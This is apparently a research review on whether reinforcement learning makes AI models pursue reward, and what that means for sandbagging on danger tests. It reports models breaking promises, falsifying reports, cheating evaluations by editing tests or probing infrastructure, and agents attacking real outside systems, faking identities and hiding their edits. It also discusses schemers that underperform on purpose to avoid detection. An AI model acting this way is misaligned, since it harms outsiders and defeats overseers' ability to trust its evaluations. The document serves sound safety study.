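Turner rejects the argument that training will eventually produce agents that aim for reward because it keeps whatever earns the most reward. He replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly want that. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training gives no advantage to wanting reward over wanting to reach the goal or wanting red things. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that their conditions fail in practice, since a real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

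Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave the main counterargument in a reply to *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argued that a system that understands the world well can get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore come to favour systems that choose actions this way. He also thought the comparison with people was weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for behaviour that earns reward.

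Steven Byrnes answered that reward and task completion may go together in the first examples an agent meets, so it could come to want either or both. Richard Ngo added that an agent may settle on some other goal before it has explored enough to learn that seeking reward gets more of it. Lukas Finnveden thought much depended on how often reward and task completion differ. If they differ only when the AI seizes control of the reward, a wish to complete tasks could survive training. But if a human rates every answer, an agent can almost always get slightly more reward by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that other features of training can favour an agent that gets slightly less reward.

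Finnveden's second case looks more like the training of today's language models, whose graders make mistakes all the time. Unlike the trash robot, language models have read about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. Turner's essay didn't analyse this case. Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still doesn't expect reinforcement learning to produce it spontaneously. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, thinks it isn't true by definition that models want reward, but that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely, a position that fits the arguments on both sides.

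Dyer and colleagues assume their agent's goal instead of deriving it from training, so none of this counts directly against them. Turner's argument does remove one possible defence of that assumption, that training a model on scores must make scores its goal.

### Reward as an end and as a means

An agent can also pursue reward without valuing it for its own sake. Carlsmith uses the example of engineers who make widgets. One engineer wants good performance reviews. Another wants good reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A third ignores the reviews and tries to make good widgets, which happens to earn good reviews too. A manager who saw only the reviews couldn't tell the three apart.

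Carlsmith calls an AI a schemer if it seeks reward in training as a way to get power later, for itself or for other AIs. For instance, it might expect high reward to protect its goals from being trained away. He put the chance that ordinary training methods would produce a schemer at about 25%, assuming the model has goals and understands its own situation.

The difference matters for sandbagging. Suppose developers want to know whether a model can hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can easily check for the banana and give full reward for success. Carlsmith argues that a model that wants reward on this task has no reason to hold back, since it would only lose reward. A schemer might give up the reward to keep the developers from learning what it can do.

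Dyer and colleagues' agent resembles a schemer in this respect, except that it keeps its danger score low to get released, whereas a schemer in training usually keeps its reward high. A schemer might also decide against sandbagging because, as Carlsmith notes, developers who caught it could study how it came to behave that way and show others a real example. The agent in the bandit model runs no such risk, because the testers check only whether its total has reached the threshold.

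### Which motives training favours

Mallen and Shlegeris ask which motives would survive training. In their simplified picture, a motive gains influence over a model's behaviour if acting on it brings high reward. Three kinds of motive can gain the most influence this way. A model may want reward itself, or something closely tied to it. It may be a schemer, with a long-term goal that requires it to get through training. Or it may have a mix of narrower drives that together earn full reward, such as one drive to pass software tests and another to write answers that a rating model scores highly.

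These kinds correspond roughly to the motives in the table. A reward-seeker is a kind of score-seeker, a patchwork of drives could be one form of trained-in incentive, and an agent with an intrinsic incentive becomes a schemer if its goals extend beyond training. Since all three can earn full reward, good behaviour in training can't show which one a model has. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, stresses that models that behave almost identically in training could behave radically differently after release. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* similarly concludes of OpenAI's o3 that "we can't tell what it is", though some readers of its reasoning took it for a plain reward-seeker.

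Other considerations favour particular motives, but none is decisive. Many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, so there are more ways to become a schemer. A patchwork of drives needs less reasoning, so it is faster. A schemer that spends all of training pursuing reward might lose its original goal from disuse and become a reward-seeker. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) points out that reward-seeking is also a simple goal that takes no roundabout planning, but the same is true of several similar goals.

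Testing before release also affects which motives a released model is likely to have, because developers select models partly by their test results. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker takes the offer, and the developers then try to train the tendency out or decide not to release the model. A schemer is more likely to refuse the offer to avoid detection. Such tests may therefore remove score-seekers, which had little reason to sandbag, and let through the agents that do sandbag.

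Motives may also change after release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that AIs that start out seeking only reward, or something close to it, could develop shared, long-term aims during use, for instance by passing information between copies. Dyer and colleagues' model does not allow for such a change.

Anthropic's *Persona selection model* (2026) gives a different account of what training does. It treats an AI assistant as a character that a language model has learned to simulate, and explains the assistant's behaviour mainly by that character's traits. If this is right, a model's conduct in a danger test depends on the character it is playing, and the model need not have any of the three motives. But Anthropic is unsure how complete the account is, and whether it will still hold as companies do more training after the initial stage of learning to predict text.

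### Would a habit of performing well prevent sandbagging?

An agent could have a good reason to sandbag and still not do it. Hebbar argues this in *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform* about a schemer that would advance its long-term goals by sandbagging, can easily protect those goals from training, and faces no precautions from its developer.

Hebbar argues that even this agent doesn't reason out how to get reward every time. It also has habits for particular kinds of task that sometimes override its explicit reasoning. During training, these habits take over at the right moments because training has shaped them to do so. But sandbagging after training is new to the agent, and in the most similar situations it has met, doing badly earned a low reward. Its drive to perform well might therefore override its long-term plan.

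If Hebbar is right, the agent may have exactly the motive that Dyer and colleagues assume and still fail to follow the best policy for satisfying it. His argument is most convincing for tasks that closely resemble training. A model that has earned reward for solving thousands of small hacking puzzles may well solve the next one before any plan to fail takes effect. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* lends some support to this view of current models, arguing that their known bad behaviours look more like reflexes than like the pursuit of reward.

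The argument is weaker for harder tasks. A long attack on an unfamiliar network takes general reasoning and planning, and an agent that is already reasoning about what to do can also consider whether success would serve its goals. Those are often the abilities that testers worry about most. An agent that can reflect on its own behaviour might also notice that its habits have worked against its goals, and would then want to get rid of them. It probably couldn't rewrite itself during a test, but it might learn to recognise when to override a habit. Mallen and Shlegeris note that a schemer has to do this anyway to behave any differently from a bundle of habits.

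Training may also have given a model habits that lower its danger score. Developers teach models to refuse many dangerous requests, so the training tasks most like a danger test may be ones that rewarded refusal. A model that refuses out of habit gets a low danger score even if it has no plan to get itself released.

A drive to perform well could even cause sandbagging, because it isn't obvious what counts as a good result on a danger test. The testers might hope to see everything the model can do or to find it harmless. Axel Højmark, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, described a model with additional capabilities training that often tried to work out an evaluation's purpose and grading criteria instead of addressing the task. In a test for sandbagging, it often did badly because it seemed to conclude that it was supposed to.

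## Do trained models pursue the scores they are judged by?

Reward-identification assumes that an agent tries to raise its danger score. Developers don't normally train models to raise that score, but they do train them to raise others, such as the share of software tests that a model's code passes. If models learn to pursue those scores, they could in principle learn to pursue a danger score too. The assumption would be somewhat less plausible if models only learned habits that happen to score well. Several experiments, most of them from 2026, bear on which of these happens.

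### A model that marks its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) studied the simplest case, in which a model can set its own reward. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, by reinforcement learning on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In one version, an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

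In the last version, the model's best policy is to give itself full marks every round. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an honest attempt earns at most $r < 1$ on average. A model that gives itself full marks earns 1, so it gains at least $1 - r$ in that round, and it loses nothing later because it can keep doing so.

The models moved towards this policy. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when the outside measure set the reward. The models' grades exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Some of this excess was ordinary overconfidence, since the models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade didn't affect the reward. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers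 right.

This shows that training on a score can raise the score without improving the work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the models were pursuing the score. The training rewarded only high grades, so a model could have learned to write the top grade after every answer as a fixed habit, without learning that grades brought reward. Turner's argument about the trash-collecting robot applies here too. To distinguish a habit from the pursuit of a score, an experimenter has to change what earns the score and see whether the behaviour changes with it.

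### Making the grader and the developer disagree

As with Carlsmith's widget engineers, a model that pursues what the developer wants and a model that pursues only high scores will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI created disagreements artificially by changing what the model believed about the grader, without changing the grader itself. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a fixed habit doesn't count, even if it once earned a lot of reward. The definition covers graders in training, graders in tests and monitors that watch a model in use. It leaves open whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

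Putting new information in the prompt is a poor way to change a model's beliefs, because capable models often suspect a test. When the researchers tried it, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preference and the user's as a test and wrote its code the way the user liked. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so it was seeking reward while appearing not to.

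So the researchers used training to give the model under study these beliefs. They had a language model write roughly 4,600 documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code with double quotation marks. They then trained the model on these documents. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, because the model under study might then have copied the behaviour without aiming for a high score.

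Most of the experiments used three Python style choices that have no right answer. A programmer can build a list with a loop or in a single expression, called a comprehension. Text can go in single or double quotation marks. A program can catch errors and carry on, or stop at the first one.

### Why one belief is not enough

In early trials, the team used documents to plant a belief about a single authority, and the results were useless. The team had trained the models to please a known authority, so it knew which beliefs ought to matter, yet behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed that they were inferring one authority's views from another's. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support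 the law, and started using comprehensions. Similarly, a model that aims to please users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards.

The solution was to make the grader and users want opposite things. The researchers train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy uses double quotation marks more often than the second, it can't be doing so to please users, because it has learned that users prefer single ones.

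Let $p_1$ be the rate of double quotation marks in the copy whose grader prefers them, and $p_2$ the rate in the copy whose grader prefers single ones. The simplest measure of the grader's influence is the difference $p_1 - p_2$. For most comparisons the researchers use the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the grader has more influence than its rival. The measure uses logarithms because a model that already uses double quotation marks 97% of the time has little room to use them more. On this scale, going from 97% to 98% counts about as much as going from 50% to 60%.

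A value of zero is harder to interpret. The two authorities might have equal influence, the model might ignore both, or it might have failed to recall the documents while writing code, which happened often in the more complicated tasks.

### Checking the method on known cases

To check the method's accuracy, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please. For example, when the documents put the grader in conflict with users, the two copies of the grader-pleasing version differed by 81 percentage points in how often they used comprehensions.

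The user-pleasing version was the exception on other tasks. By the method's measure, it leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to this version of the model rather than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had taken hold less firmly than the other two kinds. The method did show that this version leaned more towards users than the original did.

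That explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the method is better at detecting changes than at determining which authority matters more to a model. One authority's documents may be more convincing than another's, which would bias a single comparison. This bias would matter less when comparing two stages of the same model's training, since the documents are the same at both stages.

### The grader's growing influence on o3

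The main results are comparisons of that kind. Højmark and colleagues tested four checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3, taken at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at improving the model's capabilities. None had received safety training, so they differ from the o3 that the public used.

For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, covering the three points of style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They gave the copies 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the grader's influence grew relative to each of the other three authorities. The influence of those three relative to one another changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general.

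The grader's influence relative to users clearly grew on short Python tasks, but the researchers put only a 17% probability on it having grown on tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma. They don't know why the results differed.

The team also tested a choice that matters more than quotation marks. They planted in the model the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty, or the reverse. The model then got a programming task that required a certain editing tool. To get the access rights it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it.

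| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any of the documents, so the experiment didn't teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying, even though the checkpoint had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after seeing either set of documents, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty at length.

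The late checkpoint sometimes spelled out the choice in its written reasoning. In one run, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader ran unit tests, which would fail unless it finished the task. It promised not to use the tool and then used it. In another test, the model could avoid penalties only by falsifying reports to a regulator. There again, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader, while the early one's depended on them only a little.

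The team checked the most obvious of several other possible explanations on the style tasks. The late checkpoint mentioned the planted information more often in its reasoning, which accounts for part of the growth. The growth remained when the researchers counted only runs in which the model correctly recalled a preference, but this left very little data, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs on each of ten sets of tasks. Longer reasoning didn't explain the growth, and all four checkpoints did about equally well when asked directly what the documents had said.

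This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more of a reward-seeker, at least on fairly short programming tasks. It is weaker evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from one training run of one model.

### What training to cheat does

If reward-seeking is a general disposition, a model that has learned one way of cheating should also be more influenced by the grader in unrelated situations. Redwood Research had trained two models that could be used to test this, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files.

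Højmark and colleagues planted their usual beliefs in these models and in the originals, and measured how often each used comprehensions on short Python tasks. Swapping the preferences shifted behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points in the original to 15 in the version that had learned to cheat.

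Editing test files has nothing to do with comprehensions, and the planted documents never mentioned it, so gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than a trick. The much smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 shows that similar training can produce quite different dispositions. Redwood's researchers likewise thought that gpt-oss-120b had internalized the training more. Part of the difference may also come from the documents, which were all about OpenAI's grader and leadership and may have been less relevant to a model from another company.

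### Reasoning about the grader

Researchers can also look for reward-seeking in models' written reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined the same stage of o3's training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario described in the task. For example, when o3 was given an impossible programming task, it considered whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its answer and whether they would catch its workaround.

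This kind of reasoning became more common during training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no tasks of that type. The model never said this on capability tests, but broader reasoning about graders and oversight increased there too, in some tests while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

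More of this reasoning didn't always mean worse behaviour. In one test, the model filled in a private survey about its wish for power and then had to give a safety board a copy. It increasingly reasoned about what the exercise rewarded, but it gave the board false answers about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. Incentives also mattered. The model's awareness of being tested grew when a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

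One published criticism of the study is that what counts as "outside the story" depends on what whoever wrote the task had in mind, rather than on the text the model receives. Someone who sets a programming exercise may want the model to think about how it will be marked, since that is part of understanding what makes a good answer. The model can't determine whether it is supposed to consider the grader without first considering who wrote the task and why, which already counts as metagaming. One of the study's own examples is a question about whether a piece of text is part of the developers' oversight of the model, which the model could hardly answer without thinking about oversight.

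The criticism is fair, and it makes the frequency of such reasoning a poor guide to motive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves write that metagaming is not harmful in itself and can accompany good or bad behaviour. The belief experiments avoid this problem because they measure whether a model acts differently when its beliefs about the grader change, which doesn't require judging which thoughts were appropriate. The critic accepts that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, but disputes how often this happens in ordinary use.

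Safety training didn't reliably remove reasoning about the grader. On the impossible programming task, OpenAI found this reasoning in 62.1% of runs before safety training and 58.3% of the released o3's runs. In the test about falsifying records, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

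There are signs that models do some of this reasoning without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's system cards from May and June 2026. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored the model's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 had different internal representations for environments that were easy to cheat in and those that were not. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training, which is unusually direct evidence that the representation affected its behaviour.

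### How often current models cheat

Newer models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. These are some of the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
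|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Three of these models come from Google, and their cheating rates range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing the developer doesn't help much in predicting a model's rate. Heavy reinforcement learning doesn't make cheating unavoidable either, since the model at the top of the table is also one of the most capable available.

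These rates measure something different from reward-seeking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Such behaviour could come from carelessness as easily as from a wish to please a grader.

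A low rate on Gray Swan's test is ambiguous too. A model that doesn't want to cheat would do well, but so would a strongly reward-seeking model that expects graders to punish cheating. The late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

AISI's results on cyber tasks are less encouraging. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. All five models tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CyberScoop reports that more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and that the researchers suspect cheating depends on how each model was trained and aligned.

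Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when the prompt did not mention cheating, and in 8.5% when it listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to. Across all models, cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

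The drop in cheating could reflect either reward-seeking or instruction-following, because the prompt both warned the models that cheating would no longer earn a pass and told them what the user wanted. Højmark and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by setting the grader against another party. Neither explanation easily accounts for the models that kept cheating. They may have expected not to get caught, or they may have been acting out of habit.

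### How much depends on the setting

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. They expect it to be strongest in programming, where developers do a lot of reinforcement learning and tests make it obvious that the work will be graded. A model might reason about graders when it works alone on a programming task, but rely on a general sense of what pleases people in conversation.

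The little evidence available from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. OpenAI looked for metagaming in samples of real traffic and confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its programming agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures include only reasoning that the model wrote down, so they are probably too low. But they are still thousands of times smaller than the rates in OpenAI's tests, some of which exceeded 50%.

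METR, which tests how well AI agents handle long tasks, caught GPT-5.6 Sol (released in mid-2026) cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. But the critic of the metagaming study, who used the model almost every day, said they hardly ever saw it cheat. Others who leave agents to work alone on hard problems see cheating regularly. These are anecdotes, and the two groups give their agents very different work, but they fit the idea that models pursue a score mainly when the task looks like the graded exercises they trained on.

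A modeller could represent all this by including the grader's mark in the agent's reward function, with a weight that varies with the model, the stage of training and the type of task. The weight would be large for the late o3 checkpoint on the promise task, and might be close to zero for a current model helping someone plan software. Reward-identification puts all the weight on the mark in every setting, including after release, when nobody is marking the agent's work.

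The assumption also specifies which results are rewarded. The o3 checkpoints acted on their beliefs about what the grader rewarded, and the researchers could reverse the behaviour by reversing the belief. Even a strongly reward-seeking model would therefore aim for a high danger score only if it believed that the grader rewarded danger.

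## How have AI systems behaved when the score measured danger?

A hacking test rewards danger, since every successful break-in earns points. Dyer and colleagues' model predicts that an agent that wants those points will push its score up when a high score has no downside for it, and hold its score down when a high score would prevent its release. Evidence on the first prediction comes from one deliberate training experiment and from several cyber tests that went wrong in 2026. Evidence on the second comes from experiments in which researchers told a model that doing well would count against it.

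### Training a model on danger scores

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone could download, in August 2025, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a bad actor could make it by training it further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it practised tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. In cybersecurity, it practised capture-the-flag challenges in a programming environment.

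The resulting models scored lower on danger tests than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the level the company classes as "High" risk in either field. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss seemed slightly more capable in biology but did not advance the state of the art much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

During that training, the reward was a danger score, so this is the one case in which $R = s$ was literally true. But $R$ here was the feedback that the algorithm used, and feedback can raise a score without making the model want a high one, as with the models that Africa and Ting trained to grade themselves. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about motive. It is better evidence about ability, because the model still scored below o3 despite strong pressure to score well.

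The training didn't punish high scores either, but a high enough score on the final tests would have counted against releasing the model. A model that had come to want danger points, and knew why OpenAI was testing it, would have had the reason Dyer and colleagues describe to fail those tests on purpose. OpenAI's worst-case estimate therefore holds only if the model was trying to score well.

### Four cyber tests that reached real targets

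In 2026, several models went to extreme lengths to solve hacking tests, without any special training on danger scores. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents, across seven test runs, in which Claude models got into systems belonging to outsiders. Each model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. Its prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open, and no prompt listed which systems were in scope. The models ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for these tests. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

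| Model | What it did outside the test | How it described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered one company's database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into a stranger's system after its own target had shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
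| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional one, and copied and altered user data | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over a stranger's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

Such runs were very rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other case as severe. The four incidents therefore show what these models could do under unusual conditions, but they are little evidence of how often the models would do it.

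The tests gave points only for the flag, and the models attacked strangers as a way to reach it. Mythos 5, for example, published its package because it had read that someone in the fictional company would install software of that name. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents or of attempts to evade oversight. That finding can't rule out other goals, because there were only seven runs and much of the evidence came from the models' own written reasoning. But when the early version of Opus 4.6 realised that its target was out of reach, it tried to abandon the test, which is hard to reconcile with a wish for dangerous outcomes. It tried seven more times before the run ended, but another configuration error had disabled the command for giving up.

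### Changing the evidence and running it again

To find out what the models were responding to, Anthropic restarted them from points in the original records, changed something they had read, and checked whether they did the same thing again.

In one set of replays, Mythos 5 saw added signs that the internet was real just before it committed to publishing its package. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behaviour barely changed, and it acted outside the test in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. In one replay, it noted that the site looked like either the real one or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

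More explicit interventions worked better. After reading a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since reading it. With no reminder, it never stopped.

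Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so more proof made little difference. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays and 67% of those in which a registration record showed a business several years old. Telling the model that access was not permitted had a much larger effect. A notice on the company's system cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read without changing anything. A similar note from whoever was running the test cut the rate to zero.

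The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but this was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic then gave the model a command to end the task if it thought a fault had made the task impossible, without penalty as long as it gave a valid reason. The model used the command every time, within four turns of finding that its target was down.

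An agent whose reward came from break-ins would have no reason to accept that offer, because a running test gives it more chances to break in. It might obey a note from the testers, if only because it shows that somebody is watching. But it would be unlikely to ask to leave unprompted, as the early Opus 4.6 did. The replays are therefore evidence against an intrinsic incentive, most clearly for these two models. They are weaker evidence about Mythos 5, which never tried to leave and was the hardest to stop.

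It is much harder to tell whether the models wanted to finish the task or to have a grader mark it as finished. From a scope reminder, a model that wants to complete the task learns what the task is, but a model that wants a high score also learns that a flag from elsewhere may not count. Højmark and colleagues separated the two motives by changing what a model believed about the grader, whereas most of Anthropic's replays changed what the model believed about the target. Offering the model a way out came closest to testing the grader's influence, because it removed the penalty for failure. But the offer also gave the model permission to stop, and either change could explain why the model stopped.

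### How often it happens in simulation

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, in which the only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

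These rates are probably too high as estimates of everyday behaviour. Another AI model directed each simulation and tried to bring out bad conduct, and impossible tasks may be uncommon in ordinary use. In every severely harmful run, the tested model had written that something about the setting was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about how far the rates apply to the real world.

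A second set of simulations is more informative about motive because the tasks had nothing to do with danger and offered no danger score. They were jobs in software engineering, data engineering and machine learning, and systems operations, which the model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its working environment. Mythos 5, the model most willing to do harm in the hacking test, tried to cross in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1, its two successors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so even more often, in 70% of runs, although it did severe harm in only 27% of the hacking runs, so willingness to leave a sandbox is not the same trait as willingness to attack. Still, a persistent drive to finish any assigned task would explain Mythos 5's conduct in both settings, while an attraction to danger would explain only its conduct in the hacking test.

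Anthropic's training records fit this explanation. Some of its training tasks are deliberately impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. It released the second, which its employees found much more usable, but now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It later took a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished the training with a wider set of these tasks. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, this copy averaged about 2.8 for bending evidence to suit its plans, while the released model averaged about 4.1. Rewarding a model for stopping seems to weaken its drive to continue, as one would expect if training had created that drive. The comparison doesn't show whether the model aims to complete the task or to get the reward, since such training would affect either motive.

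Pursuing reward can lead AI agents to carry out attacks like these. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. When Anthropic simulated the incident, none of the ordinary Claude models it tested repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in grading did so in 38% of runs.

### The UK institute's incident

In the same month, AI agents acted against real people or organisations on the live internet during UK AISI's own testing. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models, and the institute counted 19 such actions across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Such actions therefore occurred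 in about 21% of Mythos 5's runs, 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and none of the other five models' runs.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, had seen no concealment in its own four incidents. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

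UK AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think no solution existed within the rules, which may have pushed it towards more extreme methods. But it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

An agent that only wants the flag has reason to deceive a maintainer and tidy up afterwards, because a rejected contribution brings it no closer to the flag. So although this behavior looks like scheming, it isn't much evidence that the agent has a goal of its own. It is still a reason to worry about what such an agent would do if it had one.

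### What the October follow-up added

UK AISI followed up with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which accompanies a longer technical study. In that study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in simulation. An agent that works for many hours periodically replaces its full record with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model carry on or stopped it and asked it questions.

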